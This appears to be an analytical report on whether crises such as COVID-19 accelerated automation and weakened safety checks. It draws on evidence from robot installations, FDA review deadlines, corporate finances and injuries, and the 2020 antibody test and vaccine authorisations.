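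The pandemic did change what firms bought. Tools for remote work and communication made up little more than 10% of office investments before the pandemic, but more than half of the investments that firms made because of it. Hardly any of those investments went into data analysis or software for management, planning and product design.

In Arntz and colleagues' terms, this was a crisis shift without a crisis push. It also involved little automation, since an accountant who works from home using video calls still does the accounts. The tools still seem to have been useful. In firms that invested because of the pandemic, the share of staff working from home rose by about 21 percentage points more than in comparable firms, and the share on short-time work was 5 to 7 points lower.

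### Why other surveys found more adoption

Arntz and colleagues discuss two other teams that reached more positive conclusions. Gathmann and colleagues (2024) reported that half of German firms had invested in digital technology and called this a "pandemic push". Barth and colleagues (2022) found that Norwegian firms had adopted new technology in response to COVID-19.

The German results differ partly because Gathmann and colleagues counted every kind of digital investment. Their study would include a laptop for an employee working from home, which would not count as frontier technology. The figure of one half is also weak evidence that the pandemic pushed firms to invest, unless fewer would have invested in a normal year.

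Asking firms what they bought because of COVID-19 also misses what they cancelled. Suppose a firm had planned to spend 100 on an automated warehouse in 2020, but cancelled it and spent 10 on remote access instead. It could truthfully report that the pandemic led it to adopt new technology, although it invested 90 less than planned. This may explain the Norwegian result as well, since the firms' answers can all be correct without any overall increase in adoption. Only the study by Arntz and colleagues tried to measure the investment that did not happen.

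### Jobs that machines could do

Few countries have a survey like the German one, so most researchers have instead studied whether people in automatable occupations lost more work than others once the pandemic began. Like the losses of routine jobs in America, these losses are only weak evidence of automation.

In *COVID-19 and automation*, Lábaj and Vitáloš (2024) used European survey data up to August 2022. Workers in automatable occupations were more likely than others to lose their jobs in the second and third years of the pandemic. But this had also been true before COVID-19, and the apparent effect of the pandemic disappeared once they took the earlier difference into account. They concluded that firms may not have carried out the automation they had announced.

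The losses could have come later, because many European governments were paying firms to keep their staff. In *Job loss and COVID-19*, Livanos and Ravanos (2021) forecast smaller losses in occupations that rely on social, intellectual and computer skills. They expected the differences between occupations to grow after 2022, as governments withdrew their support. Lábaj and Vitáloš's data end too early to test that forecast.

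The evidence from Colombia that the pandemic sped up automation became weaker between two versions of the same study. A working paper, *Is the Covid-19 pandemic fast-tracking automation in developing countries?* (2022), combined job openings from the public employment service with household surveys. It found that openings fell more in automatable occupations and that the difference lasted until the data ended in August 2021. Most of the effect came from the industries most affected by the government's restrictions on movement. The version that Bonilla-Mejía, Florez and colleagues (2023) published under the same title still found that openings and salaried jobs fell more in automatable occupations, but it found no evidence that the effects lasted. A temporary fall is more likely to come from closed businesses than from new machines, which firms would presumably have kept.

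*Technological change and employment following the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic in Mexico* (Conde, Filippo and colleagues, 2025) followed employment from early 2019 to mid-2022. Overall, jobs in automatable occupations did not grow more slowly than others after adjusting for workers' age, education and similar characteristics. They did grow more slowly among formal employees, who work for the firms most likely to buy new technology. Conde and colleagues suggest that low wages and widespread informal work gave other Mexican employers little reason to automate. They contrast Mexico with Chile, where wages are higher and an earlier study had found larger losses in automatable occupations.

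The Mexican data also show how much these results depend on the definition of an automatable job. About 61% of Mexican workers were in occupations at high risk of automation on Frey and Osborne's measure, but only 17% were in occupations made up largely of routine tasks.

The Austrian results seem to give more support to the idea that the pandemic led firms to automate. Abeliansky, Prettner and Stöllinger (2023), in *Infection Risk at Work, Automatability, and Employment*, reasoned that the virus added a hidden cost to employing people who work close to others. If firms responded by automating, employment should have fallen with infection risk, but only in jobs that machines could do. In data from 2015 to 2021, they found that a higher risk of infection went with larger falls in employment and hours during the pandemic in automatable occupations, but made no detectable difference in other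 occupations.

Another explanation for this contrast is that governments needed doctors, nurses and teachers to keep working but closed the businesses that employed waiters and shop assistants, whose jobs count as automatable. Ding and Saenz Molina point out that in the United States, doctors, nurses and teachers hold many of the jobs that involve close contact and are hard to automate.

The Austrian figures on hours also fit temporary closures better than automation. At an average level of infection risk, hours in automatable occupations fell by about 7% during the pandemic, while the number of people employed fell by only about 1%. Austria, like Germany, had a generous short-time work scheme, so firms mostly kept their staff and cut their hours. A firm that had permanently replaced workers with machines would have had little reason to keep those workers employed. Abeliansky and colleagues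 had no data on whether the firms had bought machines.

### Robot installations since 2019

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which also supplied the data for the IMF study, has figures on industrial robots for several years after these studies end. Firms worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, 2% fewer than in the record year of 2022, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). Installations exceeded 500,000 for the fourth year in a row. In 2025 installations rose by 11% to more than 600,000, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

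These totals might suggest that the pandemic was followed by a global boom in automation. But most of the increase was in China.

| Place | Robots installed in 2019 | Robots installed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 140,000 | about 295,000 |
| Europe | about 73,000 | 85,000 |
| United States | about 33,000 | about 34,000 |

The 2019 figures for China and the United States are from Conde and colleagues, and the European ones are from The Robot Report. Some of the numbers are calculated from published growth rates. Chinese firms installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations outside China were roughly 247,000 in both 2024 and 2025, so China accounted for almost all of the growth in 2025. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more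 slowly'*, 2026).

The pandemic reached all of these places, so if pandemics generally led firms to buy robots, as the IMF study suggested, installations in Europe and the United States should have clearly increased within four years. Europe's installations grew by an average of only 3% a year between 2019 and 2024, and American ones hardly grew at all. Installations might have fallen without the pandemic, but these figures don't point to a large effect.

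German firms installed a record number of robots in 2023 and almost 27,000 in 2024, the second-highest total. These figures are higher than the survey by Arntz and colleagues might suggest. Firms may have put off some of these purchases during the pandemic. The survey found no sign that firms were planning to catch up, but it ended in mid-2022 and its frontier category did not include ordinary robots. The 1.4 lost years may therefore have been partly a delay, at least in factories.

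### Were firms short of workers?

China's boom could be a response to a shortage of workers. About 290 million people from rural China work away from home, many in factories and on building sites. From 2020 to 2022, the government's "zero-COVID" policy made it hard for them to travel. Cities went into lockdown with little warning, and people needed a green code on their phones to use public transport or enter a workplace.

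Jiang and Li, in a draft called *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, compared about 2,200 counties by how many migrants lived there in 2015. They expected the counties that relied most on migrants to turn to automation after 2020. They had no figures on robot purchases by county, so they counted patent applications that mentioned robots and similar machines.

Before the pandemic, robot patents had followed similar trends in counties with many and few migrants. Afterwards, they grew faster in counties that had had more migrants. An increase of one standard deviation in the migrant share was associated with about 4% more robot patents. Other patents did not increase, so this was not a general rise in invention.

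The effect appeared only in counties where most local people already had jobs. Elsewhere, firms could presumably hire residents to replace the missing migrants. Jiang and Li also tested whether firms were trying to keep workers apart to avoid infection. Robot patents did not grow faster in densely populated counties or in those with more face-to-face work, which counts against that explanation. Exports and local government policy did not explain the pattern either.

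This is fairly good evidence that a shortage of workers encouraged firms to develop robots. It is weaker evidence that firms installed more of them, because a company can patent a robot in one county and sell it in another. Jiang and Li found that equipment, buildings and other fixed assets per employee rose more at publicly traded companies in counties with many migrants. But those companies are larger than most, and the figure also rises when a company loses workers without buying anything.

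The size of the shortage is also unclear. In the household survey that Jiang and Li used, the share of people who had worked away from their home town fell from 26.7% in 2018 to 12.2% in 2020. Official statistics show the number of migrant workers falling by about 5 million, or less than 2%, in 2020. The two sources measure different things, and the official count may include many migrants who were stuck at home for months. Even so, a large shortage would test the theory very differently from a small one.

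China also had reasons to automate that began before COVID-19 and continued after it, so the pandemic may have strengthened the trend but can't explain all of it. The IFR's president attributes the growth in robots to a national strategy that started about ten years ago. The IFR also expects an ageing population and the resulting shortage of workers to keep demand rising until at least 2029. Installations grew by 20% in 2025, more than two years after the travel restrictions ended.

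From 2021 American employers struggled to fill vacancies while demand was strong, so the United States can help test whether a labor shortage speeds up automation without a slump. American firms installed about as many robots in 2024 as in 2019. Installations then rose by 11% to 38,000 in 2025, mainly because food producers and businesses outside manufacturing bought more, according to the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The IFR describes this as a recovery, so purchases may have risen during the shortage and then fallen back. National totals cannot show whether the firms with the most vacancies bought the most robots. They also exclude software and self-service kiosks, which restaurants and hotels would be more likely to buy than robots.

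An older American case shows more directly how employers can respond to a labour shortage. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers, and farms lost almost half a million of them. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) concluded that farms adopted methods that needed less labour and changed which crops they grew. Jiang and Li rely on this study, but cite the case as a sudden shortage that did not lead to new technology. The farms still had customers, whereas most firms in a recession are short of customers rather than workers.

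## Drug reviewers under deadlines and companies short of money

The second claim, that crises make organisations less careful about safety, is hard to test in a real crisis because several pressures occur together. Regulators hurry, companies run short of money, and far more people start using a product. Researchers have studied haste and shortage of money separately in calmer times. Most of the evidence on haste comes from the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose drug reviewers have worked to deadlines since 1993. The evidence on shortage of money comes from workplace injuries, airline accidents and product recalls.

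### How the FDA's deadlines work

In the 1970s and 1980s the FDA had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. Critics complained that reviews took too long, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies now pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promises to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The deadline for most drugs was originally 12 months after the company applied and has been 10 months since 1997. Drugs that could be a major advance get a *priority review*, with a deadline of six months.

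The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. But once a drug was late, it could no longer count towards the target. Reviewers therefore had a strong reason to finish just before a deadline, which weakened considerably once the deadline had passed.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the FDA behaved this way. The paper used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. For priority drugs under the new law, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Priority drugs from before the law had no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month at first, then moved to the tenth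 when the deadline did. This leaves little doubt that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions.

### Were the hurried approvals less safe?

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs that it approved at any other time. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 20.5 for warnings.

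The FDA objected at once. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency published its own figures. In those figures, drugs approved near the deadline had somewhat more withdrawals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and that it could always refuse a drug if it had doubts.

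The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines, 15% later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

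The correction lowers the odds ratio for either kind of problem from 5.3 to about 3.4. The corrected percentages, 15% and 5%, are odds of 15 to 85 and 5 to 95. They also represent only about 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can change the result a lot.

The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease and how many earlier approvals the company had won. Near-deadline drugs had higher odds of black-box warnings (odds ratio 3.3) and withdrawals (6.9), and they also had more safety alerts. The estimates were still imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Most of the drugs must also have been in the 2008 study, so this was not an independent test.

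Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and left out obvious explanations for the difference. After they cleaned the data and made their own adjustments, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal about the 2008 study.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) analyzed 219 drugs from the FDA's internal database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* and also found no link between the timing of a review and later problems. They concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

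Both sides had a reputation at stake, so a study by a third team is useful. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues took every new drug the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety announcements through February 2017. According to their 2017 abstract, which appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, drugs approved near the review deadline had 1.9 times as many of these events as other drugs, with a confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1.

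Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety events as others, so a short review isn't necessarily a careless one. The FDA probably decides fastest when the evidence is clear and leaves difficult cases until the deadline forces a decision. Some of the extra problems among drugs approved near the deadline could arise because those drugs were harder to judge, although Downing and colleagues' estimate already adjusts for the length of the review. The deadline seems more likely to have about doubled safety problems than to have caused the threefold to sevenfold increases in Carpenter's two studies.

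### What a reviewer might skip

A rushed reviewer can make a drug more dangerous even if a slower one would also have approved it, because the FDA decides the dose, which patients should avoid the drug and what the label has to warn about. It usually settles the label at the end of the review, when time is shortest. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels.

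The 2012 study offers some support for this explanation. After the deadlines took effect, the FDA was less likely to take a drug to a committee of outside experts before approving it. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have been even less likely to go to a committee, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

Even if the deadlines reduced the quality of some reviews, they may have been a good policy overall, because the old reviews delayed patients' access to drugs for so long. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, drugs that the FDA approved under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life. That comparison leaves out harm from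 drugs that stayed on sale, but the gap is large.

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings (2014)* compares drugs approved before and after the law. Of those approved after it, 26.7 per 100 were withdrawn or received a new black-box warning, up from 21.2 per 100 before. This is weak evidence that haste caused the increase, because the kinds of drugs and the methods for detecting side effects also changed over those years.

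### The December rush

Reviewers also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

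The formal deadlines run from the date of each application, and the FDA reports its yearly output for a financial year that ends in September, so neither would produce a rush in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break. But outside the United States, the data mix approval dates with launch dates, which could account for part of the December peak there.

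To measure harm, Cohen and colleagues used reports of side effects that doctors, patients and manufacturers had sent to American and European databases. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease from the same year. After adjusting for disease and year, the European result was clear, but the American one was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month also had more reports. In years when regulators left an unusually large share of approvals until December, the December drugs had even more reports.

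Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues adjusted the American data for how widely patients used each drug, and December drugs still had more reports.

The extra reports could also mean that worse drugs come up for a decision in December. But December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they worked in the body, and adjusting for priority status and market size made little difference. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were timing weak applications for a decision in the December rush, which would mean applying in February for an ordinary drug or in June for a priority one. Drugs submitted in those months did not have more side effects. The problem appeared only among drugs approved in December, which suggests weaker review, though the drugs may also have differed in some way that nobody measured.

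Cohen and colleagues estimate between 1,400 and 9,000 extra deaths a year. The lower figure assumes 77 drugs approved in December each year, with about 1,200 reports per drug. If 20% of those reports are excess, that makes roughly 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death. This calculation assumes that the drug caused every reported death, but a report records only a suspicion. Many side effects also go unreported, so the true number could be higher or lower.

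The December result is in one way better evidence of weakened safety checks than the studies of formal deadlines. A week's delay harms patients about as much in October as in December, so the time of year is no reason for a lighter check. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are too cautious all year, a December review might be closer to the right standard. In that case, though, regulators should relax the standard in every month.

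### When companies run short of cash

A company that may not be able to pay its bills next month has a reason to put off safety spending, even if the accidents that spending would have prevented end up costing more.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw linked government records of injuries at individual American workplaces to the accounts of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. Rates also rose when a company's cash flow fell and dropped when it improved.

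Badly managed companies may have both large debts and many accidents, so the link between the two is weak evidence that debt causes accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at changes in cash that were unrelated to workplace conditions. In 2004, for example, Congress temporarily cut the tax on profits that American companies brought home from abroad, which gave some of them a windfall. Injuries fell at companies that received such windfalls. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that higher injury rates substantially reduced a company's value, so saving money on safety probably left owners as well as workers worse off.

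Nancy Rose had found a similar pattern in aviation. *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) covers 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest for smaller airlines. Rose used profits from before the accidents, because a crash can drive away passengers and cause a loss. Fatal crashes were too rare for her to reliably measure how profits affected them.

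Product recalls are more closely related to the testing of new products than workplace injuries or plane crashes are. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017), by Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to have to recall a product. This fits the idea that these companies had spent less on quality, although a recall also depends on someone finding the defect.

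Companies can cut corners even when they are not near bankruptcy. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared companies that only just met stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Those that only just met the forecasts had higher injury rates, and had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. Their managers, much like FDA reviewers in the last month before a deadline, had a target that was easier to see than the harm that meeting it could cause.

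### Injuries in booms

Reported workplace injuries usually fall in recessions and rise in booms, which suggests that lack of money alone doesn't explain how dangerous work is.

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), Kerwin Charles, Matthew Johnson and colleagues followed American metal mines as world metal prices rose and fell. A single mine has almost no influence on those prices, so the price changes are a good test of what happens when a company's product becomes more valuable. When prices went up, injury rates rose substantially and so did violations of safety rules, even though the mines were earning more.

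The opportunity-cost argument also explains this result, because a mine that stops work to repair a machine or train its staff loses more money when metal is expensive. But Charles and colleagues also found that injuries fell when price changes gave a mine's owner more cash without making the mine's own output more valuable. More cash therefore reduces injuries while higher demand increases them, and in these mines the effect of demand was larger.

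This makes the two claims about crises hard to combine. If a slump speeds up automation because companies lose little by stopping production, they should also lose little by stopping for safety work. A company with few orders and plenty of cash would then have good reason both to install new machines and to check them properly. Safety is more at risk at a company with little cash and a full order book.

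Some of the fall in recorded injuries during recessions, however, comes from underreporting. Jan Boone and Jan van Ours (2006), in *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?*, compared accidents and unemployment across rich countries. Reports of non-fatal accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal accidents, which are much harder for employers and workers to hide, did not follow the same pattern. Boone and van Ours concluded that workers reported fewer injuries because they feared losing their jobs.

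That fear seems to have been reasonable. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (2011), which they later wrote with Jean-Philippe Wuellrich and Josef Zweimüller, used Austrian records that followed individual workers. People who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs afterwards, and workers at firms where layoffs seemed likely reported fewer moderate injuries.

Under-reporting probably does not explain the mining result, because safety violations, which inspectors record, rose along with injuries. But it does make accident figures less reliable when a company is under pressure. Monitoring is part of safety diligence, so workers' silence about injuries is itself a loss of diligence.

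### Which pressure matters more in an emergency?

The evidence that lack of money causes harm is stronger than the evidence that haste does. Cohn and Wardlaw examined changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety, and the mining study found the same effect with a different method. The deadline studies rely on a small number of drugs with serious problems, and the two sides still disagree about the data. The December study covers many more drugs, but it uses side-effect reports, which are a rough measure of harm.

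Recessions may not make technology less safe overall, because they leave companies with less cash but also with fewer orders, and the studies don't show which effect is larger outside mining. Pandemics and wars are more worrying because some companies face a surge of orders. A small manufacturer that suddenly had to produce ten times as many medical devices would be under pressure from high demand, and might also be short of cash until its customers paid.

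The research on haste is more relevant to how carefully people check a new technology. It also identifies a reason to rush that should be stronger in an emergency. Everyone can see when a regulator is late, but the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and may never be traced to a rushed review. The pressure to approve something is much greater when newspapers are printing daily death counts than at the end of an ordinary December.

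But the effect will not be the same size in an emergency. An FDA deadline shortens the last stage of a process in which companies have typically spent five to ten years testing a drug on people. An emergency can shorten the tests themselves, which could do far more damage than a hurried label. The deadlines also came with fees that paid for more reviewers, while an agency in a sudden crisis has to manage at first with the staff it has. On the other hand, each week of delay does more harm in an emergency, so a much larger share of the haste is justified. A regulator may also move staff from routine work to one urgent product and examine it more closely than usual.

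Cohen and colleagues suggest that, to counter the December rush, regulators could hold drugs from busy periods and review them again in January, before they go on sale. In an emergency, people would already be using the product by then, so a second review would protect them only if the regulator had kept the power to withdraw the product.

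## Antibody tests and vaccines in the United States in 2020

On 16 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests that nobody outside the companies had checked. Seven weeks later it reversed the policy, because some of the tests worked poorly and many came with false claims. Also on 16 March, a volunteer in Seattle received the first dose of Moderna's experimental vaccine. The FDA authorized the vaccine for public use in December, after a trial with 30,000 people had shown that it worked very well. The same agency handled both products in the same emergency, so the pandemic alone can't explain why the vaccine's release went so much better than that of the tests.

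### The legal standard in an emergency

Normally a company can sell a new medical device only if the FDA has "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Since 2004 the agency has also been able to grant emergency authorisation, once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. *Easing Medical Device Regulatory Oversight* (2021) lists four conditions for this: the disease is serious or life-threatening; the scientific evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective; the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks; and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

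"May be effective" is a much lower standard than the normal one. According to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, a manufacturer typically submits about 2,000 pages for full approval of a test, compared with 100 to 200 for emergency authorisation. In return, the law lets the FDA require companies to monitor and report harm. Patients must be told about the product's known risks and the gaps in the evidence, and they can refuse it. The FDA can revoke the authorisation.

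The law does not specify how much evidence is enough and requires the FDA to consider clinical trials only "if available", so the agency has a lot of discretion. In 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers for far more than the legal minimum. In March of that year, it let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation, rather than lowering the standard for granting it.

### The government's own test fails

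The FDA's first serious mistake of the pandemic was being too strict. On 4 February it authorised a diagnostic test from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Diagnostic tests detect the virus itself and show whether someone has the disease now. The CDC sent its test to public laboratories around the country, but some soon found that one component gave false positives. They could not confirm that the test worked, so they could not use it.

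Other laboratories were ready to develop their own tests. Gibbs and Javitt point out in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* that the FDA normally lets laboratories use most tests they develop themselves without its review, and that it did so in the 2009 influenza pandemic. This time it insisted on authorising them first. On 24 February the association of public health laboratories asked for an exception, and the FDA refused. On 29 February the FDA let certified laboratories start using a test once they had validated it and apply for authorisation afterwards.

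Here the crisis made the regulator stricter than usual, contrary to the claim that crises weaken safety checks. The delay lasted several weeks, during which the virus spread and the country had almost no way to detect it. The FDA had also authorised the test that failed, so its review did not guarantee a working product.

The FDA later defended its caution by reporting that 82 of 125 applications from laboratories had problems with test design or validation. Gibbs and Javitt, who are lawyers for test makers and laboratories, reply that such problems can include missing paperwork and do not show that a test gave wrong results. Both points are fair, but in February the alternative to a laboratory's imperfect test was usually no test, and the FDA probably gave that too little weight.

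### Antibody tests without review

Antibody tests detect the proteins that the immune system makes in response to an infection. Because antibodies take a week or more to appear, these tests are useful for finding past infections but not for diagnosing current ones. The policy of 16 March let companies sell them without authorisation if they validated the tests themselves and notified the FDA. Each report of a result also had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that doctors could not use it alone for diagnosis.

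FDA officials Shah and Shuren explained the agency's reasoning in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Researchers needed to know how far the virus had spread, and a wrong antibody result seemed less dangerous than a wrong diagnostic result. The FDA also intended the tests to be used only by specialised laboratories, whose staff could judge whether a product was good enough. Some of these laboratories checked the tests before using them.

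Companies responded quickly. Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell a test, according to Fierce Biotech. *The Role of Antibody Testing for SARS-CoV-2* (2020) reports that by 17 April the number was more than 91, and the FDA had authorised only four products. At the end of April, 164 developers had tests on the market, according to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021). By 4 May the FDA had authorised 12 tests, most of them in the previous few days.

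The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *Preliminary Findings of the Subcommittee’s Coronavirus Antibody Testing Investigation* (2020), a memo by Democratic staff, describes how little the FDA knew about these products. In a briefing on 17 April, officials said that they had not validated any of the 101 test kits on sale under the policy. They had asked companies to state that their tests were valid but had not asked for the data, instructions or packaging, and they did not know how many tests companies had distributed. The team that reviewed applications was also responsible for policing the market. A separate government group had offered to check tests, but companies had sent it only seven.

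Politicians had encouraged the rush. On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy antibody tests rapidly so that immune people could go back to work. Nine days later, a House subcommittee began investigating whether the tests were accurate. The White House was considering "immunity certificates", although scientists did not yet know whether antibodies protected people from a second infection. The government also required insurers to cover the tests in full.

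*Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes some of the companies that sold the tests. Some had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". Another falsely announced that it had emergency authorisation, and news outlets reported its test as a breakthrough before the FDA denied the claim.

### How accurate were the tests?

In April, researchers in San Francisco ran one of the first independent comparisons of antibody tests, reported in *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance* (Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues, 2020). They tried 12 tests on 108 blood samples taken before the pandemic, so any positive result had to be wrong. This let them measure each test's *specificity*, the share of uninfected people who test negative.

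Specificity ranged from 84.3% to 100%. The least specific test gave a false positive for 17 of the 108 samples, and five of the 12 tests were below 95%, one of them only barely. The tests also differed in *sensitivity*, the share of infected people who test positive. Among patients whose symptoms had begun more than 20 days earlier, the tests detected antibodies in 82% to 100%, but that group had at most 11 patients. In the first five days of symptoms, they detected antibodies in only 18% to 43%, so doctors should not have used them to diagnose a current infection.

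Whitman and colleagues' results show that buyers could not rely on a test just because it was on the market. The team used the tests it could obtain in early April, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all the tests on sale was poor. Dimech, Curley and colleagues (2023) later reported more extreme results from abroad in *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, with specificities from 56% to 100% among kits suitable for poorer countries.

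Even 95% sounds high, but it can mean that most positive results are wrong. Suppose that 2% of people have had the virus, and that a test has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 90%. Out of 10,000 people, the results would be:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have had the virus | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Have not had it | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

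Only 180 of the 670 positive results are correct, or 27%. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the share of people who have had the virus, the share of positive results that are correct is

*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

The same test would be far more useful where more people had been infected. If 20% of people had had the virus, as an April survey suggested for New York City, 82% of positive results would be correct. At a prevalence of 2%, retesting everyone who tested positive would raise that share from 27% to 87%, if the two tests' errors were independent.

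A person with a false positive might visit elderly relatives or stop wearing a mask, believing they were immune. False positives could also distort research on the spread of the virus, which was the FDA's main reason for the policy. A researcher who knows a test's error rates can correct for them and recover the true figure of 2% from the 670 positives. But if the specificity were 93.3% instead of 95%, a population in which nobody had been infected would also produce 670 positives. Researchers therefore needed the independent accuracy figures that the FDA had not required.

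### The reversal in May

On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers of antibody tests to apply for emergency authorisation, with their data, within 10 business days. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA tightens oversight of antibody tests for COVID-19* that the agency would publicly name companies that failed to do so. The FDA also set minimum accuracy levels for the first time, at 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity.

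Companies could measure that accuracy on as few as 30 positive and 75 negative samples. A test that gave false positives on three of the 75 negative samples would pass with a specificity of 96%, but its true specificity could be between about 89% and 99%. West and colleagues recommended at least 100 samples of each kind. The new rules still seem to have excluded the worst products. By November, *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* listed 61 distinct authorised tests with estimated specificities of about 95% to 100%.

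Removing the tests already on the market took much longer. Companies could keep selling while the FDA reviewed their applications. MedTech Dive reported that almost 200 tests were still on sale at some point after the reversal. The FDA first revoked an authorisation on 16 June, after the National Cancer Institute found that the test performed poorly. By 1 February 2021, the FDA had removed 225 tests from the list on its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 companies on an import alert. It had not recalled any tests that customers had already bought.

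The 225 removals don't show how many tests were inaccurate, because a company could also be put on the banned list for missing the application deadline. Most of the removed products had never been authorised. Javitt, Gibbs and colleagues (2020), in *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, complain that the repeated policy changes also hurt serious manufacturers, some of whom waited months for an answer.

In February 2021, Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's medical device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostic tests, called the policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed sales without review. They also blamed the officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy. They wrote that other causes may have contributed to the flood of tests, but "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19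 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints parts of their account.

Other countries also bought bad tests, which supports the point about other causes. Britain paid $20 million for two million kits that turned out to be unusable. Scientists at Oxford University found the problem when they checked the kits, so the British government did not rely on the results, though it lost its money.

### How the vaccine programme saved time

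Most experimental vaccines fail, so developers usually finish one step before they pay for the next. They test safety on a few dozen people, then try different doses on a few hundred, then run a large trial. They build up production only when success looks likely.

In 2020 companies did much of the work of developing vaccines at the same time. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech combined the early and late stages into one continuous trial. Manufacturers began mass-producing doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The FDA reviewed data as they came in, so it had already seen much of the evidence when the final applications arrived. The companies could also start quickly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the messenger RNA technology that Pfizer and Moderna used.

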